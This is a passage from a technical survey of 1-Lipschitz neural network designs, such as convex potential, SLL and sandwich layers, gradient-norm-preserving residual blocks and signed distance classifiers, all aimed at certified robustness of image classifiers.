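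The resulting architecture, LiResNet, trained at depths where plain GloRo networks failed. With 18 blocks, the plain convolutional network didn't converge on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, while LiResNet's certified accuracy was slightly higher than with 6 blocks. Hu and colleagues credit the residual connections with better gradient propagation. This may be because the block is close to orthogonal when the trained convolution is small. If the convolution has norm 0.1, for example, every singular value of the block lies between 0.9 and 1.1.

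They also changed the loss. The GloRo output depends only on the rival closest to winning, and with many classes that rival keeps changing. During the first 100 epochs on Tiny ImageNet, it differed from one epoch to the next for more than 30% of the images, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Their EMMA loss raises the scores of all rivals at once:

$$\ell=-\log\frac{\exp f_y}{\sum_i\exp\big(f_i+\tilde\epsilon_iK_{yi}\big)},\qquad \tilde\epsilon_i=\min\!\Big(\max\!\Big(\frac{f_y-f_i}{K_{yi}},\,0\Big),\,\epsilon\Big).$$

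Here $y$ is the correct class and $K_{yi}=\|w_y-w_i\|K$. The loss does not raise the correct class's score. It also adds nothing to the score of a rival that already beats the correct class, so training focuses on accuracy first. If a rival trails by less than the required margin, the loss raises its score to an exact tie. The optimizer treats $\tilde\epsilon_i$ as a constant because otherwise $f_i$ would cancel out of the tied term and receive no gradient.

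### What rescaling gains and what it costs

Rescaling needs much less computation than most orthogonal convolutions. For $c$ input and output channels and an $n\times n$ image, Prach gives the computation needed to constrain the weights as order $c^3$ for AOL, $n^2c^2$ for power iteration and $n^2c^3$ for the Cayley transform. With 64 channels and 32×32 images, and ignoring constant factors, the Cayley transform needs 1,024 times as much computation as AOL and 64 times as much as power iteration.

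Memory limits were one practical reason for LiResNet's design. Hu and colleagues say BCOP, Cayley and SOC layers did not easily fit in memory with 224×224 images. They could have used orthogonal convolutions in LiResNet, but found that GloRo worked better in their experiments and was much more efficient to train. The efficiency argument has weakened since 2023, because adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) slows training on images of that size only slightly when batches are large.

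Rescaling also works for layers that have no orthogonal version, such as the 1×1 convolution with stride 2 that doubles the number of channels, and it lets any layer suppress directions that don't help distinguish the classes. For example, the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0 is 1-Lipschitz and deletes a coordinate, while a square orthogonal layer has to pass that coordinate on until a narrowing or pooling layer removes it.

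The same freedom means a layer can suppress useful directions by accident. Many singular values fell to zero in the rescaled layers that Li and colleagues trained. Once several layers have shrunk a direction, both its signal and the gradient that could restore it are weak. The certificate is still calculated as if the network had the full slope that the bound allows. Kai Hu and Matt Fredrikson, who had both worked on LiResNet, later built LipNeXt from orthogonal matrices because these make the product bound tight.

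### Do trained AOL layers become orthogonal?

Prach and Lampert chose the name "almost-orthogonal" because of what they saw after training. They computed $J^\top J$, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian, for the third layer of their smallest model, a 3×3 convolution with 192 channels. In the central part of this matrix, most diagonal entries were close to 1 and most others were very close to 0. In a 288×288 section of $J^\top J$ for one layer of a more conventional network, most off-diagonal entries were also close to 0, but a few were clearly not, so some pairs of the Jacobian's columns still overlapped.

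They attribute this to the loss, because overlapping columns make AOL shrink the weights more, which reduces the range of the outputs and makes large margins harder to reach. The absolute values in $s_i$ may explain why most overlaps nearly vanish while a few remain. The slope of $|G_{ij}|$ has size 1 however small $G_{ij}$ is, so the pressure to remove an overlap doesn't weaken as the overlap shrinks, unlike the pressure from the squared penalty in Parseval networks. An overlap remains only if it lowers the loss by more than the extra shrinking raises it.

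The evidence is thin because it covers only one layer in each of two networks and consists of matrix entries instead of singular values. Even small shortfalls of the singular values from 1 can compound in a deep network. The smallest AOL model has 28 layers, and if each kept 99% of a gradient's length, 75% would remain at the input, but at 95% per layer only 24% would. The layers also started out orthogonal, so the images show that training kept them nearly orthogonal, but not that it would make other layers orthogonal. In *LipNeXt*, Hu and colleagues make the stronger claim that AOL layers and two related residual designs end training nearly orthogonal even if they didn't start that way, but they cite no measurement for it.

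If the finding holds generally, a square AOL layer preserves gradients nearly as well as an orthogonal one, without an orthogonalization step, and its bound is nearly tight. A widening AOL layer would still lose some gradients, as any widening layer with orthonormal columns does.

AOL shrinks overlapping columns even when the true norm is well below the limit, as the random matrix showed, so it pushes layers towards orthogonality whatever the task. Orthogonal layers in a network trained with AOL would therefore not show that image classification itself favours them. Spectral normalization doesn't push layers towards orthogonality, and the singular values that fell to zero in Li and colleagues' networks suggest that training doesn't either.

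## How do residual layers and jointly constrained layers reach the same bound?

The methods described so far keep a network 1-Lipschitz by limiting each weight matrix separately. A designer can instead limit a whole layer, including its activation and any shortcut around it. Such a layer can be 1-Lipschitz even if some of its matrices exceed the usual limit.

A residual layer computes $x+g(x)$, so it can exceed a Lipschitz constant of 1 even when $g$ is 1-Lipschitz. The bound from the previous section, 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of $g$, is then 2, and $g(x)=x$ reaches it. Ten such layers would multiply distances by 1,024. Halving every layer's output would bring the bound back to 1, but it would also halve the gradient in any direction in which $g$ is flat. A better approach is to control the direction in which $g$ changes. For example, $g(x)=-2x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2, yet the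 layer outputs $-x$ and preserves every distance.

### The convex potential layer

*A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) builds a suitable branch from a convex function. In one dimension, the slope of a convex function never decreases, so subtracting a small multiple of the slope at each of two points from that point never moves them further apart. If the multiple is too large, the points pass each other and can end up further apart.

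Let $w_i$ be the rows of a matrix $W$, and let $\varphi$ be a convex function whose derivative is the activation $\sigma$. For ReLU, $\varphi(t)=\tfrac12\max(t,0)^2$. The function

$$f(x)=\sum_i\varphi(w_i^\top x+b_i)\quad\text{has the gradient}\quad\nabla f(x)=W^\top\sigma(Wx+b).$$

The convex potential layer (CPL) takes one gradient descent step on $f$:

$$z=x-\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W^\top\sigma(Wx+b).$$

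To see why this step size works, call it $h$ and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes $s_i$, which for ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid lie between 0 and 1. The layer's Jacobian is $I-hW^\top DW$. For any vector $v$,

$$0\;\le\;v^\top W^\top DWv=\sum_i s_i\,(w_i^\top v)^2\;\le\;\|W\|^2\|v\|^2,$$

so the eigenvalues of the Jacobian lie between $1-h\|W\|^2$ and 1. With $h=2/\|W\|^2$, they lie between −1 and 1. The Jacobian is symmetric, so it cannot stretch a vector by more than its largest absolute eigenvalue, and the layer is non-expansive. The minus sign in the layer is essential, because adding the same branch could give an eigenvalue of 3.

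Meunier and colleagues derived CPL by treating depth as time. In the differential equation $\dot x=-\nabla f(x)+Ax$, with $f$ convex and $A$ skew-symmetric, the distance between two trajectories never grows. A network has to replace continuous time with discrete steps. The simplest step for the skew-symmetric part, $x+Ax$, lengthens vectors, since $\|x+Ax\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|Ax\|^2$. The midpoint rule gives the Cayley transform instead, and the exact solution gives the matrix exponential used in skew orthogonal convolution (SOC). A gradient step on $f$ gives CPL.

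$W$ can have any number of rows, but the layer's output always has as many values as its input. CPL networks therefore widen by adding channels of zeros and narrow by dropping channels. Meunier and colleagues estimate $\|W\|$ by power iteration and run 100 iterations before certification.

A finite stack of linear gradient steps can represent any 1-Lipschitz linear map with a square matrix exactly, although Meunier and colleagues state in an appendix that such stacks cannot approximate every 1-Lipschitz linear map. The matrix of a linear gradient step can be any symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between −1 and 1. By the singular value decomposition, a square matrix of spectral norm at most 1 factors as $P\Sigma Q^\top$, where $\Sigma$ has this form and the orthogonal matrices $P$ and $Q^\top$ are products of reflections, which also have it.

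### One inequality for several layers

CPL uses the same step size for every hidden unit. Suppose $W$ has two perpendicular rows of lengths 10 and 1. The step size is then 2/100, so the first unit can reverse a change along its row, while the second can shrink a change along its row by at most 2%.

Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, give each unit its own step size. Their SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) replaces $\|W\|^2$ with a diagonal matrix $T$:

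$$z=x-2W^\top T^{-1}\sigma(Wx+b),\qquad WW^\top\preceq T.$$

The inequality means $v^\top(T-WW^\top)v\ge0$ for every $v$. In the example, $T$ can have diagonal entries 100 and 1, which lets both units reverse changes along their rows.

With the change of variables $\tilde W=T^{-1/2}W$, the proof is the same as for CPL. The inequality becomes $\|\tilde W\|\le1$, and the layer's Jacobian, $I-2\tilde W^\top D\tilde W$, has eigenvalues between −1 and 1.

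The linear layer with weight matrix $\tilde W^\top$ is also 1-Lipschitz, so each choice of $T$ gives both a linear layer and a residual one. Araujo and colleagues use this to recover several earlier methods, including the almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer from the previous section.

| Choice of $T$ | Linear layer | Residual layer |
|---|---|---|
| $\|W\|^2I$ | Spectral normalization | CPL |
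| $I$, with $WW^\top=I$ | Orthogonal layer | $x-2W^\top\sigma(Wx+b)$ |
| $T_{ii}=\sum_j\lvert WW^\top\rvert_{ij}$ | AOL | SLL with all $q_i=1$ |
| $T_{ii}=\sum_j\lvert WW^\top\rvert_{ij}\,q_j/q_i$ | AOL with trained factors | SLL |

The positive numbers $q_i$ in the last row are trained along with the weights. Araujo and colleagues prove that this $T$ satisfies the inequality with the Gershgorin circle theorem, which locates the eigenvalues of a matrix from its row sums. It also follows from a sum of squares like the one for AOL. With $G=WW^\top$,

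$$v^\top(T-G)v=\sum_{i<j}|G_{ij}|\Big(\sqrt{q_j/q_i}\;v_i-\operatorname{sign}(G_{ij})\sqrt{q_i/q_j}\;v_j\Big)^2\ge0.$$

With ReLU, the $q_i$ do not let the layer compute any new functions, although Araujo and colleagues, who use ReLU in their experiments, expect them to make the layer more expressive. Multiplying each row $i$ of $W$ and its bias $b_i$ by $q_i$, then setting every $q_i$ to 1, multiplies $T_{ii}$ by $q_i^2$. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(q_i z) = q_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for positive $q_i$, the factors cancel and the layer computes the same function. The $q_i$ can still affect training.

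They also prove that, among all diagonal $T$ for which $T-WW^\top$ is diagonally dominant, AOL's choice brings $\tilde W\tilde W^\top$ closest to the identity. They offer this as an explanation of why AOL layers become almost orthogonal, but the theorem covers only rescalings of a fixed $W$, not how training changes $W$. The condition $WW^\top\preceq T$ is weaker than diagonal dominance, so it sometimes allows a smaller $T$, as with the three vectors 120° apart in the previous section. Finding the best $T$ under the weaker condition requires solving an optimization problem for each matrix, which Araujo and colleagues consider impractical for large layers.

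### The semidefinite bound

The SDP in SLL's name stands for semidefinite programming, a type of convex optimization in which a matrix that depends on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) used it to bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole network.

The product of the layer norms assumes only that the activation is 1-Lipschitz. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) points out that this wastes information, because the slope of ReLU also stays between 0 and 1. The difference matters for the network

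$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The product bound for this network is 2, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. With the absolute value in place of ReLU, the same weights would compute $2|x|$, so a bound that covers every 1-Lipschitz activation can't be smaller than 2.

The semidefinite bound uses the slopes as follows. When the network's input changes by $\Delta x$, let $\Delta v_i$ be the change in the input of hidden unit $i$, $\Delta z_i$ the change in that unit's output and $\Delta y$ the change in the network's output. If the slope is between 0 and 1, $\Delta z_i$ has the same sign as $\Delta v_i$ and is no larger in size, so $\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\ge0$. Now suppose that for some weights $\lambda_i\ge0$,

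$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2-2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\;\ge\;0$$

for all values of $\Delta x$ and the $\Delta z_i$. The sum is never negative, so $\|\Delta y\|\le L\|\Delta x\|$. The left side is a quadratic expression, which is never negative exactly when its matrix of coefficients has no negative eigenvalues. A solver looks for the $\lambda_i$ that allow the smallest $L$.

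For the network that computes $|x|$, setting $L=1$ and $\lambda_1=\lambda_2=1$ turns the left side into $(\Delta x-\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2)^2$, which is never negative, so the semidefinite bound is 1, the exact Lipschitz constant. For a single SLL layer with $L=1$ and $\lambda_i=2/T_{ii}$, the condition reduces to $WW^\top\preceq T$. SLL applies the semidefinite bound to one layer at a time and computes $T$ from a formula instead of using a solver.

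*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the semidefinite bound as the tightest that can be computed in polynomial time, but notes that it scales very poorly. The matrix has rows for every hidden unit. Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, report that earlier attempts to enforce the bound during training struggled at around 1,000 units. They also point out that the 2019 paper was wrong to claim even tighter bounds from multipliers that couple different units. Only separate weights $\lambda_i$, as above, give a valid bound.

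### The sandwich layer

Wang and Manchester build the semidefinite bound into the weights, so training needs no solver. Their sandwich layer places an activation between two matrices that share one constraint:

$$z=\sqrt2\,U^\top\Psi\,\sigma\big(\sqrt2\,\Psi^{-1}Vx+b\big),\qquad UU^\top+VV^\top=I.$$

$\Psi$ is a diagonal matrix of positive trained numbers. The constraint requires the combined matrix $(U\;V)$ to be row-orthonormal. A rectangular version of the Cayley transform produces this matrix from unrestricted parameters, and the layer can have any number of inputs and outputs.

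Either matrix can have a norm of up to $\sqrt2$, so the product of the two norms can reach 2. The layer is still 1-Lipschitz. Its Jacobian is $2U^\top DV$, because the diagonal matrices $\Psi$ and $\Psi^{-1}$ cancel. Take any vectors $x$ and $y$ of length 1, and let $a=Uy$ and $c=Vx$. Then

$$4a^\top Dc=(a+c)^\top D(a+c)-(a-c)^\top D(a-c)\;\le\;\|a+c\|^2\;\le\;2.$$

The first inequality holds because the slopes in $D$ are between 0 and 1. The second holds because $a+c$ is the row-orthonormal matrix $(U\;V)$ applied to a vector whose squared length is 2. So $y^\top(2U^\top DV)x\le1$, which means the Jacobian's spectral norm is at most 1.

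The absolute value again shows what the joint constraint allows. With

$$V=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad U=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},$$

we have $UU^\top+VV^\top=I$, and the layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)=|x|$. (Wang and Manchester use as many outputs as hidden units, so their version returns $|x|$ and a zero.) Separate limits would halve this output. The joint constraint permits larger weights because the two ReLUs are never active at the same time.

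When fully connected sandwich layers are stacked, the second matrix of each merges with the first matrix of the next, giving an ordinary feedforward network. Wang and Manchester proved that a network's weights satisfy the semidefinite inequality for a given bound if and only if this construction can produce them. With ReLU, that includes every network whose weight matrices all have norm at most 1. Producing all the possible weights requires the matrix $\Psi$, but with ReLU it doesn't enlarge the set of functions, because it passes through the activation and only rescales the biases.

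A test on a toy problem measured how much of the permitted slope each design uses. Networks with eight hidden layers and a Lipschitz bound of 1 were fitted to a square wave, which jumps between 0 and 1. The steepest slope found was 99.9% of the bound for both sandwich and SLL networks, 77.2% for AOL and 74.1% for orthogonal layers. With a bound of 10, the sandwich network reached 94.0%, SLL 67.9%, orthogonal layers 64.5% and AOL 47.9%. In the sandwich network with a bound of 1, the product of the weight norms was about 65.9.

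This comparison is weak evidence about orthogonal layers in general, because Wang and Manchester used ReLU as the default activation, which shrinks gradients in such networks. Orthogonal layers with MaxMin would have been a stronger competitor. MaxMin can't simply replace ReLU inside CPL, SLL or sandwich layers, because their proofs require an activation that acts on each value separately with slopes between 0 and 1.

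### Can a residual layer preserve every gradient?

Brau and colleagues left residual blocks out of their 2023 network because it was unclear whether such blocks could be gradient norm preserving (GNP). If $K$ is the Jacobian of the added branch, the block's Jacobian is $I+K$, and the GNP condition becomes

$$(I+K)(I+K)^\top=I\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad KK^\top+K+K^\top=0.$$

A CPL block with ReLU and a row-orthonormal $W$ meets this condition almost everywhere. The following argument is a derivation from the formulas above, not a theorem quoted from one of these papers. Since $WW^\top=I$, the norm of $W$ is 1 and the block is $x-2W^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)$. Wherever no entry of $Wx+b$ is zero, $D$ has a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one. Let $P=W^\top DW$. This matrix is symmetric, and

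$$P^2=W^\top D\,(WW^\top)\,DW=W^\top D^2W=W^\top DW=P,$$

so $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the rows of the active units. The branch has the Jacobian $K=-2P$, which gives

$$KK^\top+K+K^\top=4P-2P-2P=0.$$

The block's Jacobian is $I-2P$ except at inputs where some entry of $Wx+b$ is zero, which lie on finitely many hyperplanes. It reverses vectors in the range of $P$ and leaves perpendicular vectors unchanged, so it is a reflection and preserves every gradient's length.

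Parts of this result appear in the literature. Meunier and colleagues note the case with one row and no bias, which is the Householder activation. Araujo and colleagues list the general layer $x-2W^\top\sigma(Wx+b)$ with $WW^\top=I$, but claim only that it is 1-Lipschitz.

The GNP block is a familiar function in a new form. Along row $w_i$, it changes the coordinate $t=w_i^\top x$ to

$$t-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t+b_i)=-|t+b_i|-b_i,$$

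and it leaves all directions perpendicular to the rows alone. An orthogonal matrix, absolute values on some of the coordinates and the transposed matrix would do the same, apart from signs and shifts. A GNP network can therefore contain residual blocks, but blocks of this kind add no functions that orthogonal matrices and absolute values can't already express.

### When the rows are not orthonormal

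CPL divides by $\|W\|^2$, so multiplying $W$ by a constant only changes the effective size of the biases. A CPL block is therefore GNP if the rows of $W$ are perpendicular and equally long. For SLL, perpendicular rows are enough, because $T$ corrects for their lengths. If the rows are linearly independent, every combination of active and inactive units occurs for some input, so for ReLU these conditions are also necessary.

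Otherwise the layer remains 1-Lipschitz but shortens some gradients. Each eigenvalue $\mu$ of $W^\top DW/\|W\|^2$ lies between 0 and 1 and scales the gradient in its direction by $1-2\mu$. The gradient keeps its length if $\mu$ is 0 or 1, and disappears if $\mu$ is 1/2. With $W=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$, the matrix from earlier examples, the result depends on which units are active:

| Active units | Scale factors | Squared gradient norm kept, random directions |
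|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 1 | 100% |
| First only | 1 and −0.53 | 64% |
| Second only | 1 and 0.24 | 53% |
| Both | 0.71 and −1 | 75% |

Activations with slopes strictly between 0 and 1 have the same effect. Even if $W$ is row-orthonormal, a tanh unit with slope $s$ scales the gradient's component along its row by $1-2s$, so that component vanishes when $s = 1/2$.

Meunier and colleagues acknowledge that the true Lipschitz constant of a CPL network may be well below its bound, which would make the certified radii smaller than necessary. They suggest this as a reason their networks resisted attacks much better than SOC networks but had similar certified accuracy. Their attack ran for only ten steps, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

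Small singular values shrink the gradient much less in CPL than in a spectrally normalized linear layer. With all units active, a direction with a relative singular value of 0.1 has $\mu=0.01$ and keeps 98% of its gradient, compared with 10% in the linear layer, because most of the gradient passes through the shortcut. This is consistent with the results of Meunier and colleagues, who trained CPL networks with up to 1,000 convolutional layers without batch normalization or gradient clipping, although the extra depth did not improve accuracy.

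## When does the certificate equal the true distance to the decision boundary?

A certified radius can never exceed the distance from the input to the decision boundary, where the prediction changes, but it can be much smaller. The two-class case shows why. Let $F$ be a 1-Lipschitz score whose sign decides the class, so that the boundary is the set where $F=0$. If $p$ is the boundary point nearest to $x$ and $d(x)$ is its distance, then

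$$|F(x)|=|F(x)-F(p)|\le\|x-p\|=d(x).$$

The certificate $|F(x)|$ equals the distance only if $F$ changes at the maximum allowed rate of 1 all the way from $x$ to the nearest boundary point $p$. For example, if $F(x)=x/2$, the input $x=1$ has a certificate of 0.5 but is at distance 1 from the boundary.

The signed distance function, which equals $d(x)$ on one side of the boundary and $-d(x)$ on the other, always gives the exact distance. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a direct proof that it is 1-Lipschitz. In the main case, $x$ and $y$ lie on opposite sides, and the segment between them crosses the boundary at some point $w$, so $d(x)+d(y)\le\|x-w\|+\|w-y\|=\|x-y\|$. The printed lemma assumes only a path-connected domain, but this step needs the whole segment to lie in the domain, so the domain should be convex. Every two-class classifier therefore has a 1-Lipschitz score that makes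 the same decisions and certifies the largest possible radius, although finding that score by training is difficult.

### Unit gradient near the boundary

The signed distance function has a gradient of length 1 wherever the nearest boundary point is unique. Conversely, Brau and colleagues (2023, Theorem 1) proved that if $F$ is smooth with a gradient of length 1 on an open set containing the boundary, then $F$ equals the signed distance on some open set around the boundary.

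The proof by Brau and colleagues follows the gradient. Suppose $F(x)=s>0$, and move from $x$ against the gradient at speed 1. The score falls at a rate of 1, so this path reaches the boundary after a length of exactly $s$, and the distance is at most $s$. It is also at least $s$, because no path can change $F$ by more than its own length. The path is therefore the shortest one, which makes it a straight line, and its endpoint is

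$$x^*=x-F(x)\,\nabla F(x).$$

For such a score, one forward pass gives the distance to the boundary, and one backward pass gives the closest adversarial example. An attack on an ordinary network needs many passes to estimate either. The argument holds only where the path stays in a region where $F$ is smooth and has unit gradient, so the theorem applies only in a region around the boundary.

### Why the gradient cannot be smooth and of length 1 everywhere

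Brau and colleagues cite a 1996 theorem by Sakai, which implies that a smooth function on all of $\mathbb R^n$ whose gradient has length 1 everywhere must be affine. A classifier that uses such a function as its score could only have a flat decision boundary.

In ordinary Euclidean space the theorem has a short proof. By the argument above, the gradient paths are straight, and nothing stops them, so they continue forever in both directions. Let $v$ and $w$ be the gradients at two points $x$ and $y$. Then $F(x+tv)=F(x)+t$ and $F(y-tw)=F(y)-t$ for every $t$. Since $F$ is 1-Lipschitz,

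$$|F(x)-F(y)+2t|\le\|x-y+t(v+w)\|.$$

Dividing by $t$ and letting $t$ grow gives $2\le\|v+w\|$. Two vectors of length 1 can satisfy this only if they are equal, so the gradient is the same everywhere.

A curved boundary requires at least one point where the function is not smooth. Brau and colleagues give the example $F(x)=\|x\|-1$, whose boundary is the sphere of radius 1 around the origin. Its gradient, $x/\|x\|$, has length 1 everywhere except at the origin, where the gradient paths from all directions meet. At $(3,4)$ the score is 4 and the gradient is $(0.6,0.8)$, so the formula for $x^*$ gives $(0.6,0.8)$, which is the nearest point on the circle, at distance 4.

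Brau and colleagues therefore require unit gradient only almost everywhere, which a network of gradient norm preserving (GNP) layers can provide. This weaker condition doesn't guarantee an exact distance, even close to the boundary. For example, a network can compute $F(x)=\max(x_1,x_2)$ by applying MaxMin and keeping the larger value. The gradient of $F$ is $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ except on the line $x_1=x_2$, and its decision boundary has a corner at the origin. At $(1,\,0.9)$ the score, which is also the certificate, is 1, but the nearest boundary point is the origin, about 1.35 away. The certificate is therefore about 74% of the true distance, and the ratio is the same at $(0.01,\,0.009)$, a hundred times closer to the boundary. Theorem 1 doesn't apply here because the line $x_1=x_2$, where $F$ isn't differentiable, crosses the boundary.

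### Several classes: the unit pair difference condition

Brau and colleagues call a multi-class network a signed distance classifier if, for every pair of classes $i$ and $j$, the gap $f_i-f_j$ equals the signed distance to the boundary between those two classes. The gap between the two highest scores is then the distance to the nearest change of prediction, with no division by $\sqrt2$.

Each gap must therefore have a gradient of length 1, and GNP hidden layers don't ensure this on their own. With such layers, the gap's gradient is exactly as long as $w_i-w_j$, the difference between two rows of the last weight matrix. If the two rows are opposite vectors of length 1, the gradient has length 2, and if they are equal, it is zero. The last layer has to satisfy

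$$\|w_i-w_j\|=1\quad\text{for all }i\neq j,$$

which Brau and colleagues call the unit pair difference condition.

They offer two ways to meet it. The bounded version is a row-orthonormal matrix, whose rows are all $\sqrt2$ apart, divided by $\sqrt2$. It gives the same predictions and certified radii as an ordinary orthogonal last layer, because it only moves the division by $\sqrt2$ from the certificate into the weights.

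The unbounded version lets the rows have any length. It starts from an unrestricted trained matrix $U$ and runs a few steps of L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm, to reduce

$$\Psi(U)=\sum_{h<k}\big(\|U_h-U_k\|^2-1\big)^2.$$

Backpropagation goes through these steps. Brau and colleagues introduced this version because orthogonal rows make training harder when there are many classes.

The unbounded version probably can't help much, for a geometric reason. Points that are all at distance 1 from one another form a regular simplex, the generalization of an equilateral triangle, and any two such simplices differ only by a rotation or reflection and a shift. So if the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are classes, every unbounded matrix is a bounded one with the same vector added to each row. Adding that vector changes all the scores by the same amount, so the prediction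 and the margin stay the same. The two versions can therefore represent the same classifiers, although they may train differently.

### The unitary-gradient network

The unitary-gradient neural network (UGNN) combines these last layers with strictly GNP hidden layers. It has five convolutional blocks, each with two 3×3 Cayley convolutions, a GNP activation after each convolution, and a step that rearranges every 2×2 patch of pixels into channels. It then has two fully connected layers, which Björck iteration keeps row-orthonormal, and ends with the unit pair difference layer.

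No layer outputs more values than it receives. For a CIFAR-10 image, the five blocks have 3, 12, 48, 192 and 768 channels, with height and width halving from one block to the next, and the last rearrangement leaves 3,072 channels at a single position. The number of channels grows with depth, so most of the convolutional weights are near the end of the network. The two trained kernels in the first block have 162 weights in total, and those in the fifth have 10.6 million.

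Brau and colleagues trained each variant four times for 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, using a loss with a target certified radius of 0.5. For comparison, they trained three earlier 1-Lipschitz networks that widen in places (LargeConvNet, ResNet9 and LipConvnet-5) for the same radius. The UGNN's best accuracy was 6.3 points below that of the best comparison network with normalized inputs and 1.6 points below with raw inputs. Accuracy differed by at most 0.5 points between the bounded and unbounded last layers in any setting, including the tests with enlarged images, which fits the simplex argument.

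The experiments also tested the absolute value as an activation that needs less computation. Brau and colleagues say it causes no significant loss in the three competing networks. The drop was below or close to one point in four of the six comparisons, but LipConvnet-5 lost 1.9 points with normalized inputs and 3.3 with raw ones.

### How close did the certificates come to the true distance?

Brau and colleagues measured tightness by dividing each image's certified radius by the length of the smallest successful perturbation an attack found. The table gives each network's average ratio over roughly 6,700 to 7,900 correctly classified test images.

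| Network | Normalized inputs | Raw inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet9 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| LargeConvNet | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| LipConvnet-5 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| UGNN | 0.96 | 0.70–0.71 |

The UGNN's certificates were the tightest in both columns. With normalized inputs, they were on average 96% of the distance to the adversarial example found by the attack. The true figure may be higher, since the attack may not have found the nearest one.

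The two columns are not directly comparable because, for raw inputs, Brau and colleagues used a different attack and required every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. This restriction can only lengthen the shortest perturbation, so it can lower the ratio even if the certificate equals the distance to the boundary. It can't fully explain how the columns differ, because the other three networks had higher ratios with raw inputs.

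A tight certificate can still be small, because the decision boundary may pass close to the image. The normalized column also measures distances in different units. Normalization divides pixel values by their standard deviation, which is about a quarter on CIFAR-10, so a radius of 0.5 on normalized images is about 0.12 on the original ones.

Brau and colleagues also found that the UGNN had higher certified accuracy than the rival networks at every radius tested, up to 0.5, but this doesn't show that it is more robust on the original images. They used the UGNN version for images enlarged to 256×256, where distances are about 8 times larger, so a radius of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.06 on the original. The rival networks first shrank the enlarged images back to 32×32 by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which returned the pixels to their original scale and lost the benefit of the larger distances.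 Averaging each 8×8 block and multiplying by 8 is also 1-Lipschitz, and would have let the rivals train on inputs with values eight times larger.

### Last-layer normalization

Singla and colleagues had taken a different approach to the last layer in 2021. They dropped the requirement that its rows be orthogonal and put the actual distances between rows into the certificate. Let $g$ be the network up to the last layer, which is 1-Lipschitz, and let $f(x)=Wg(x)+b$. If the network predicts class $l$, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the gap to a rival $i$ by

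$$\big|(w_l-w_i)^\top\big(g(x+\delta)-g(x)\big)\big|\le\|w_l-w_i\|\,\|\delta\|.$$

The rival can't catch up until this change is as large as the gap. Taking the rival that could do so first gives the certified radius

$$r(x)=\min_{i\ne l}\frac{f_l(x)-f_i(x)}{\|w_l-w_i\|}.$$

The class that sets the certified radius need not have the second-highest score. Take the scores 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 again, and suppose the first class's row is at distance 0.5 from the second's and 2 from the third's. The second class's score could reach the first's only at a distance of $0.7/0.5=1.4$, but the third's could reach it at $1.8/2=0.9$, so the certified radius is 0.9.

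Leaving $W$ unrestricted gave poor results, because its rows often grew long. The harm probably comes through the cross-entropy loss, which is low when score gaps are large, even if the radius is small, so training does little to increase the radius further. Singla and colleagues instead say that long rows make the denominator larger and the certificate smaller, but doubling all the rows and biases also doubles the gaps and leaves every radius unchanged. Their remedy, last-layer normalization, rescales each row to length 1 but leaves its direction free.

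The tests on CIFAR-100 used LipConvnet networks of 5 to 40 layers, built from skew orthogonal convolutions and MaxMin. Ordinary accuracy rose most in the 15-layer network, by 4.80 points. In the same network, certified robust accuracy (CRA) at radius 36/255 rose by 4.71 points.

| LipConvnet-15 on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal last layer | 42.92% | 28.81% | 17.93% | 10.73% |
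| Last-layer normalization | 47.72% | 33.52% | 21.89% | 13.76% |

These results advanced the state of the art in 2021. The gains were smallest with 40 layers, at 1.10 points in accuracy and 1.71 points in CRA at radius 36/255. The lack of a significant gain on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, is consistent with the explanation that orthogonality becomes more restrictive as the number of classes grows. Leaving the directions of the rows free also lets the network give similar classes similar rows, which neither orthogonal rows nor the unit pair difference condition allows.

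Last-layer normalization also makes the unit pair difference condition unnecessary for an exact certificate. If the hidden layers are strictly GNP, the gradient of $f_l-f_i$ has length $\|w_l-w_i\|$ almost everywhere, so dividing the gap by that length gives a score with unit gradient for any two distinct rows. A UGNN could therefore use last-layer normalization and keep its tight certificates. This result doesn't apply to the LipConvnets that Singla and colleagues tested, which aren't strictly GNP because their first layer widens.

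### Learning a signed distance from one class

Signed distances also suit anomaly detection, where a system sees only normal examples and has to recognize unusual ones. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* trains a network to estimate the signed distance to the edge of the region that the normal data occupy. A low score marks an anomaly. The method generates its own negative examples by starting from random points and moving them along the gradient towards the network's current boundary. The loss for an example with label $y=\pm1$ is

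$$\lambda\max\big(0,\,m-yf(x)\big)-yf(x).$$

The first term penalizes scores on the wrong side of a margin $m$. The second term always rewards larger scores for normal data and smaller scores for negatives, which pushes the slope towards 1.

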